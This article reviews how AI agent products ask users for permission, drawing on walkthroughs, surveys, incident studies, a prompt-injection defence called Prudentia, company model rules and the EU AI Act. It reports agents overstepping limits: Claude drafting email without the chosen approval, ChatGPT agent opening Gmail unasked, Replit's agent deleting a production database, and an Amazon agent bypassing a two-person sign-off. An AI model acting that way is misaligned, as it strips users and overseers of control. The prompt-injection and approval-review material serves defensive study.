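Agents also send email, sort files and use websites for people who never type a command. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five such products for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. When a product offered a limited permission, such as access to a folder or to a Gmail account made for the experiment, they granted it. They then asked the agent to do something the permission covered, repeated the request under every available setting, withdrew the permission and tried again.

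### Five products in spring 2026

| Product | When it asked | Choices | How long a grant lasted | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat | Before every action that needed a permission | Approve or refuse | One action | Nothing to withdraw |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Not at all in these tests | None | No grant to give | Nothing to withdraw |
| Codex | Before going beyond its limits | Approve each request, or turn on an automatic reviewer | Automatic review covered every tool in the session | User could turn the reviewer off at any time |
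| Claude chatbot | Before actions set to "Needs approval", with exceptions | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Until the user changed the setting | Change the setting or disconnect the service |
| Claude Cowork | Before using or deleting files in a folder | Allow or refuse | As long as the session existed, even if reopened later | Not possible within the app |

In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT users had to approve each action and couldn't approve any in advance. In agent mode, however, where ChatGPT controlled a browser on OpenAI's computers, it opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI had promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". The agent may have kept that promise if opening a mailbox isn't consequential, but then OpenAI or its model decided which actions were consequential, and the user had no setting to change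 that.

Most surprisingly, the Claude chatbot sometimes created email drafts without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected for that action. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action `approvalRequired: false`. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log is stronger. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

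According to the label, users would be asked. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to approve every draft could not. A draft that the user has requested does little harm, though, and many people would be glad to skip the question.

Permissions were hard to withdraw in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A new session started without the old permissions, but an old session kept them, despite a warning that suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently revoke permissions only through the operating system's controls or by uninstalling the app.

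### What has changed since

OpenAI has withdrawn agent mode, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*, which directs users to ChatGPT Work, a product with a cloud browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that by default this browser asks before using a website. When a site needs a password, the agent pauses, and the user types it into a form the model can't see. The browser then stays signed in until the user clears its data, so a sign-in for one task can give the agent access in later ones.

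Ordinary ChatGPT now lets people approve actions in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it can also offer to allow later low-risk actions, or all supported ones, through the same account. Users can reset an account to its default level, but disconnecting the app takes a separate step.

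These levels may not suit people with one repetitive job. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained about having to approve every small update to a project list in the note-taking app Notion. The user wanted to allow updates to selected pages, or all updates for the next 30 minutes. OpenAI's levels sort actions by risk instead, and OpenAI lists editing a record among the actions that may need extra review. The user might therefore have to either answer more requests than they want or grant much broader permission than they need.

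Anthropic is combining the Claude chatbot and Cowork into one product. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes, which change what the setting for each tool means:

| Mode | "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Always ask" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks | Asks | Doesn't run |
| Auto | Runs, usually with no automatic check | Runs unless an automatic check flags it | Asks | Doesn't run |
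| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks | Doesn't run |

The behaviour that Michael and Roesner reported is now documented, at least for Auto mode, and Anthropic has begun adding the missing setting, "Always ask". But Auto is becoming the default on most paid plans. Someone who chose "Needs approval" in spring and never chose a mode may stop receiving requests without having changed anything. "Needs a check" would be a more accurate name for the "Needs approval" setting.

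"Always ask" has limits too. The user's answer replaces the automatic check. That may be worse if people review requests the way Anthropic's paid testers did, although someone who has singled out one tool will probably look harder. The setting covers only that tool, and Claude may get the same information through another one. Choosing "Always allow" for the tool later, even on a phone, overrides "Always ask".

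Cowork still needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. Users can also delete old tasks, which should prevent anyone from reopening them with their old permissions.

In Codex, the automatic reviewer now handles requests to edit files outside the permitted folders, visit new websites and call tools that need approval. But when Codex operates other programs on the computer, requests to use an app still go to the person.

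Employers can override some of these choices. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can't permanently allow tools that change data unless an administrator lets them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Tools that only read data are exempt if their makers have labelled them as read-only. Most makers of custom connections haven't done this, so members also have to spend attention on approving harmless lookups, though nobody designed the system to require that.

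### Permissions that only widen

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products. As of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people set the agent's scope, such as which folders or websites it could reach, and 14 let people write policies.

Wang and colleagues warn that the scope of an agent's permissions tends to grow, because each "always allow" adds to it and hardly anything reduces it. They found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any support for narrowing it. Michael and Roesner were more positive about the five products they tried, most of which let users change a permission later. Both findings can be true if users can usually undo a grant once they find the right menu, but the product never suggests doing so.

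This happens partly because a request offers a broader grant when the person is tired of being asked. Once they accept, the agent stops asking about the actions covered, so nothing reminds them that the grant exists. A user who adds one standing rule a week and removes none has 52 after a year, some for projects that ended months earlier.

An agent with broad access can do damage even if nobody ever clicks "always allow". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, traces the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. The study also describes an Amazon agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud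 service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Wang, Li and Tian propose letting users tighten limits during a session and notifying them when their accumulated grants have substantially widened an agent's access. Expiry dates would also help, because access would shrink unless the user renewed it. Users would have to answer some requests again, but a request to renew a rule nobody has used for three months should be easy to refuse.

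### Who knows what the user wants

Wang and colleagues argue that no automatic reviewer can replace people, because only the user knows what they intend. An instruction like "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would object to. Whether an agent may read a certain file can depend on facts about the user's work that appear nowhere in the conversation, and a more capable model would still lack those facts. They add that a model reviewing another model may fall for the same malicious instructions.

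They prefer that people state their limits directly, because software can check a rule such as "read only files in this project" without inferring what the user would accept. A reviewing model has to infer this when it decides whether a system file is relevant to a bug.

Their last argument is that the industry agrees with them, since none of the 21 products automatically checked actions against the user's request. This argument is weaker now because Claude Code's auto mode, which was a preview then and is now the default, does roughly that.

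The case for automatic reviewers starts with the main agent's conflict of interest. OpenAI says it trains that agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, and it doesn't get tired. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automatic review than with manual approval. Someone who would otherwise answer 200 requests in a week would answer about one, and could spend several minutes on it.

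I think Wang and colleagues are right that intent has to come from the user, but this doesn't show that the user should approve individual actions. Someone who presses Enter without reading tells the agent nothing about what they want. The argument better supports asking people for information the reviewer lacks, such as whether an unknown person who wrote to the agent is a relative, and letting a model judge whether a command is destructive. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that models find ambiguities in a task before it starts, so that the user can settle them while still thinking about the task.

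Automatic review is also easier to accept if users know about it and can turn it off, neither of which was true of the Claude chatbot in the walkthroughs.

### Asking less often by tracking where data came from

Some requests exist only because the software can't detect whether an attacker has influenced the agent. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Many products therefore ask for permission before every consequential action, although most pages and emails contain no such instructions.

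Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe an agent named Prudentia that asks only when untrusted data could have affected the action. The software labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources inherits their restrictions. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

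{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

The agent may take a consequential action without asking if it had seen no untrusted data when it chose the action. It may also send data without asking if every recipient is allowed to read it. Otherwise the software asks the person.

In the auditor example, once the agent had read the vendor's note, it would need approval to send the auditor anything made from the invoice rows, even a harmless file of totals.

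To avoid this, the software hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The model can pass the text to a tool, or to a second, isolated model, without seeing it. Prudentia can also use the rules to plan a route that needs fewer approvals. If it has to read the untrusted text, it can first ask the person to vouch for that text. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the person can vouch for the email once instead of approving all ten jobs separately.

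Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Agent | Approvals needed across the tasks it completed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks where data came from | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted text (an earlier system, FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
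| Also plans around the rules (Prudentia) | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7% for FIDES). On a second benchmark, in which the agent commented on or upvoted posts, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted the basic agent when nobody was there to stop it. The tasks in this benchmark suit Prudentia's method unusually well because the agent can comment on or upvote a post without reading it.

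The study had no human participants. The researchers counted the requests a person would have received, and assumed that this person would approve the legitimate ones and stop any attack. Earlier experiments give little reason to assume that people would stop attacks. This matters most when someone vouches for data, because one careless approval marks everything in the email as trusted, including an eleventh job that an attacker added. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let people vouch for sharing private data in the same way, because whether sharing is acceptable depends too much on the situation.

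Prudentia also addresses only attacks. An agent that misunderstands its user can delete the wrong folder without having read anything untrusted, and Prudentia wouldn't make it ask for permission first. But software decides when a request is necessary, so the agent can't avoid one by sounding confident, only by finding a plan that doesn't need one.

### What the makers' rules say about asking

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These mostly guide training and don't block anything.

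The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 weighs the drawbacks of stopping to ask against the harm a mistake could do. It tells Claude to look for ways to keep working on a long task, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making its choices easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. It also says Claude should preferably raise concerns before starting a task, because abandoning one halfway, as with the half-moved customer database, can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

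Editions of OpenAI's Model Spec before the October 2026 update took a similar approach. The model was to weigh the problems a wrong assumption could cause against the burden of asking, and to limit both by making its actions easy to undo and its questions easy to understand.

Guidance on how to ask comes mainly from general rules about honesty. Anthropic's constitution rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, which would cover a request that calls a command "routine" without mentioning that it deletes something. It also forbids influencing people in ways that bypass their reason. Under its test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The earlier Model Spec likewise barred the model from steering users towards its own agenda by concealing relevant facts or using selective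 emphasis.

Such rules apply to what the model writes, not to labels written by a product team, default modes, or buttons that offer a broader grant. The walkthroughs found most of their problems in those parts of the product. Even a perfectly honest model could have operated under a setting called "Needs approval" that didn't always require approval.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with oversight and manipulation in separate provisions.

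Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Providers must therefore consider approval fatigue, and a prompt that people approve without reading would be poor evidence of effective oversight. But the article covers only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so it usually doesn't apply to an agent that fixes code or sorts email. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

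The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Distorting people's behaviour can be the objective of the technique or just its effect. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system might learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for instance by exploiting flaws in its training on human feedback.

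In principle, then, the ban could cover an agent that had learned to win approval with misleading requests. But it requires significant harm, which would exclude most cases. A request that misled somebody into transferring their savings might qualify, but one that played down a needless software update probably wouldn't.
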